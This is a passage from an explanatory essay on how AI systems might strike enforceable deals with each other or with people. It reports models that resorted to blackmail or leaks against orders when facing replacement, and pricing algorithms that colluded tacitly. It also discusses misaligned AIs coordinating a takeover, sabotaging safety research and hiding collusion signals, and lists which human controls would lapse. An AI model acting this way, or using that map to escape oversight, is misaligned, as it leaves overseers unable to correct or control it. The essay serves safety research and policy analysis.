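People can also gain under the same numbers. People and A together have 70 against B's 30. If A and B plan to take 50 each, people can offer A 60 and keep 40, which leaves both people and A better off. B can then make a better offer to A or to people. Under any division, someone could gain by switching sides, so the bidding never settles and the outcome depends on whose offers the others believe.

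People can negotiate openly and use courts, while AIs that plan a takeover have to keep it secret and can't sue each other. Any one of those AIs could also sell the secret to people. An AI that wants only a modest amount may prefer a safe payment to a share in a risky attack.

Enforceable deals could also spare people a war. If A and B fight over data centres with real weapons, they will kill bystanders. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, Elara-3 settles largely to prevent such deaths. An AI loyal to people could examine an enforcer too complex for them to understand, but people would first need good reason to trust that AI.

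Salib and Goldstein expect trade to give AIs a lasting reason to stay at peace with people. In an online discussion, one of them concedes that this isn't guaranteed, because conditions could change so that no trade benefits both sides. If that happened, two misaligned AIs would have to leave people a share only if people could still withhold something the AIs needed.

### What people control

For now, people control nearly everything that a large deal between AIs would require.

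| What people control | What they could notice or stop | When that control would lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Production of chips that run only the enforcer | AIs run the factories and their suppliers without human workers |
| Data centres | Large new installations, and the power supply to them | AIs maintain and defend the sites, or people can't manage without them |
| Validators | Deposits and contracts on a public blockchain | AIs control enough of the validators |
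| Exchanges | Attempts to turn digital assets into ordinary money | AIs can buy what they need directly with digital assets |
| Legal ownership | Who owns the machines and accounts, which courts can seize | The law lets AIs own property, or courts can't enforce their orders |

People have the most control over a jointly built enforcer at factories and data centres, because an enforcer strong enough to restrain either party can't be small. If it runs on new chips, thousands of people at several companies have to make and install them. Validators and exchanges matter more for escrow because they could freeze a deposit, but that would not stop an enforcer that already has its own machines.

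Seeing the enforcer is also not enough if people misunderstand its purpose, as the governments that help build Consensus-1 do. People would have to check the specification and the finished system as carefully as a rival AI would, though they might be the least capable inspectors.

People must also be willing to use their control. If one country refuses to make the chips, another may agree in order to get ahead. If A's data centres also run hospitals and payment systems, switching them off would hurt people immediately, while the danger from the deal might still look remote. So this control could weaken long before any AI runs a factory by itself. If A and B sustain a deal only by threatening to stop cooperating, they need no enforcer, deposit or contract, so none of these controls would reveal the deal.

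### Markets that people supervise

Several proposals would use the same devices to serve people. Tomašev and colleagues want AI agents to trade inside a market connected to the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure only through channels that people monitor. The market would have contracts and AI judges, and every agent would be tied to a legal owner, including agents that other agents create. Software would search the record of transactions for signs of collusion, such as price-fixing among supposedly independent agents. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop trading if activity suddenly surged.

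The main objection, which Tomašev and colleagues raise, is that the market is valuable only if it affects the outside world, and every channel to the outside is a possible leak. They want people to approve consequential actions but admit that the volume could overwhelm the reviewers. If 10,000 agents each make one approval request a minute, they make 14.4 million a day. A reviewer who spends a minute on each can handle 480 in an eight-hour shift, so the market would need 30,000 reviewers a day. Safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones unless customers will pay extra for certified safety.

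### AI agents that obey treaties

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states deploy agents that follow their government's instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. If two rival states did this, each could rely on the other's agents to refuse orders that would break the treaty, which would reduce the need for intrusive inspections.

A particular concern in the article is "henchmen", its term for agents that are loyal to a state and break treaties for its benefit without orders. Other governments could not tell whether the state had ordered the breach, so a state that intended to keep its word would struggle to prove it. The article also cites experiments in which AI agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

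The main difficulty is making the agents reliable, and *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that it is hard to design AI systems that consistently obey any given set of constraints. A state would also have to show its rivals that its agents are treaty-following and that it has no other kind in reserve. That would bring back some of the inspections the proposal is meant to avoid. The article leaves aside agents that private companies deploy.

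### Early agreements between states

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that the United States and China might do best to agree on how to share future resources before either knows who will win the race for advanced AI. In its example, each country controls 10 units of resources and has an even chance of gaining a decisive lead. The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser would keep 1. If each country values every tenfold increase equally, it would value this gamble no more than a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each country 5,000.

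A deal becomes harder to reach as the likely winner becomes clearer. With these numbers, a state that thinks it has more than about a 92 percent chance of winning will refuse an even split. The states would therefore have to sign early, when the means of enforcement are still new. Forethought suggests that the states could grow at matched rates so that neither can win by a single betrayal, or install AI systems that would damage their own side if it broke the deal. They could also jointly build an impartial military under AI control. Forethought is more hopeful than not that enforcement is possible, but recognises that leaders may find such methods too strange or untested.

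Forethought's main worry is that people would make lasting decisions before they were wise enough. In the 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth, and most sold them almost immediately for trivial sums. Forethought suggests limiting how much anyone can commit, perhaps to 10 percent of their future claim, and allowing deals to be cancelled if they were clearly unwise when people made them. States could also make deals that last for a fixed period, though both sides might then race for a stronger position before the next negotiation. A reader of Forethought's summary of the argument, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, objects that powerful parties have often broken their deals.

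Forethought's general argument for such deals is that they benefit every party and hurt nobody else. The second claim is doubtful when two countries with about a fifth of the world's population divide most future resources between them. Forethought answers that two centres of power would leave more room for different values than one. This answer compares the deal with outright victory by one state, but people elsewhere might prefer an agreement that included them.

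### Why an AI might not believe an offer from people

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes that people pay misaligned AIs to help make later AIs safe. An AI could reveal that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research, or report the signals AIs use to collude with one another. In return, its developer would donate money to a foundation that serves the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for judging whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

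The proposal is for AIs with at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI expects a more capable successor to replace it soon. It could help that successor take over and hope for a reward. But the successor may have different goals and doesn't exist yet, so the two can't agree on terms, whereas people can negotiate with the AI now.

The main obstacle is that the AI may not believe people will keep their promise. Suppose an AI values resources in proportion to their amount and has a 1 percent chance of seizing everything. If it is certain that people will keep their promise, it should accept any offer above 1 percent of everything. If it thinks the chance is only 1 in 10, they have to offer more than 10 percent. With the same doubt, an AI that has a 30 percent chance of winning would need an offer of more than three times everything there is, so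 no offer would work. An AI that would be content with much less is easier to satisfy, but it too needs to believe the offer. Redwood Research notes that people can't simply keep raising the offer, because a very large one may look like a lie.

An AI has good reasons to doubt a deal its developer offers. It can't take the developer to court. Trustees could sign for it, but the law does not yet provide a good way to bind them to an AI's interests. Developers also train AIs on invented facts and test them with invented situations, so a real offer may look like another test. Two rival AIs could inspect an escrow with their own equipment, but an AI inside a company sees mostly what the company shows it.

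Even negotiating is risky for the AI. If it admits to being misaligned, the developer can use the admission to retrain it or lower the offer. By default the AI won't remember the conversation, while the developer can keep a record. Redwood Research suggests that companies promise to compensate an AI for coming forward. It also suggests that they adopt a marker for the AI's input that only they can produce and that they never attach to a lie. Companies could also show that they keep their promises by making small deals and fulfilling them immediately.

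*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* focuses on deals that a few developers, researchers or funders could start, on the view that there will probably be little political will. Such a group could pay an AI money but could not promise it legal rights that a later government would respect, let alone a share of outer space.

The AI's promise may be unreliable too. Redwood Research notes that an AI may agree to a deal in one conversation and fail to act on it in another, or may offer a deal when it was never hiding anything. To reduce these risks, developers could train the AI on documents about the agreement and pay only for help they can verify. If neither side can trust the other, a misaligned AI has more reason to make deals with others.

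### What present AI systems have done

AI systems can already make deals with one another when people provide the means. The contract experiments by Tewolde and colleagues and by Wyse and colleagues show that language models can use an enforcer, but they don't show that the models would look for one.

Pricing software comes closer to unprompted cooperation. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. In the best-known experiment, published by Emilio Calvano and colleagues in 2020, simple learning algorithms in a simulated market also learned to punish a price cut with a temporary price war, though nobody had told them to collude. The retaliation kept prices high without an outside enforcer, and in a real market customers would have paid those higher prices.

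*Treaty-Following AI* also cites tests in which leading models facing replacement or a change in their goals resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information, often against direct orders. These tests show that models sometimes break rules, but none involved a deal with another AI.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, plans to test whether current models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. It hopes to steer the models towards safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how a conflict plays out that leave no party worse off. Redwood Research has called for experiments on whether current models can keep a deal with people.

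There appear to be no public reports of AI systems that, without instructions, built an enforcer, placed assets in escrow to bind one another, or punished another AI for breaking a deal. This is weak evidence about future systems, because current ones control few resources worth dividing. A tacit arrangement like the one between the pricing algorithms would also leave no contract to find.
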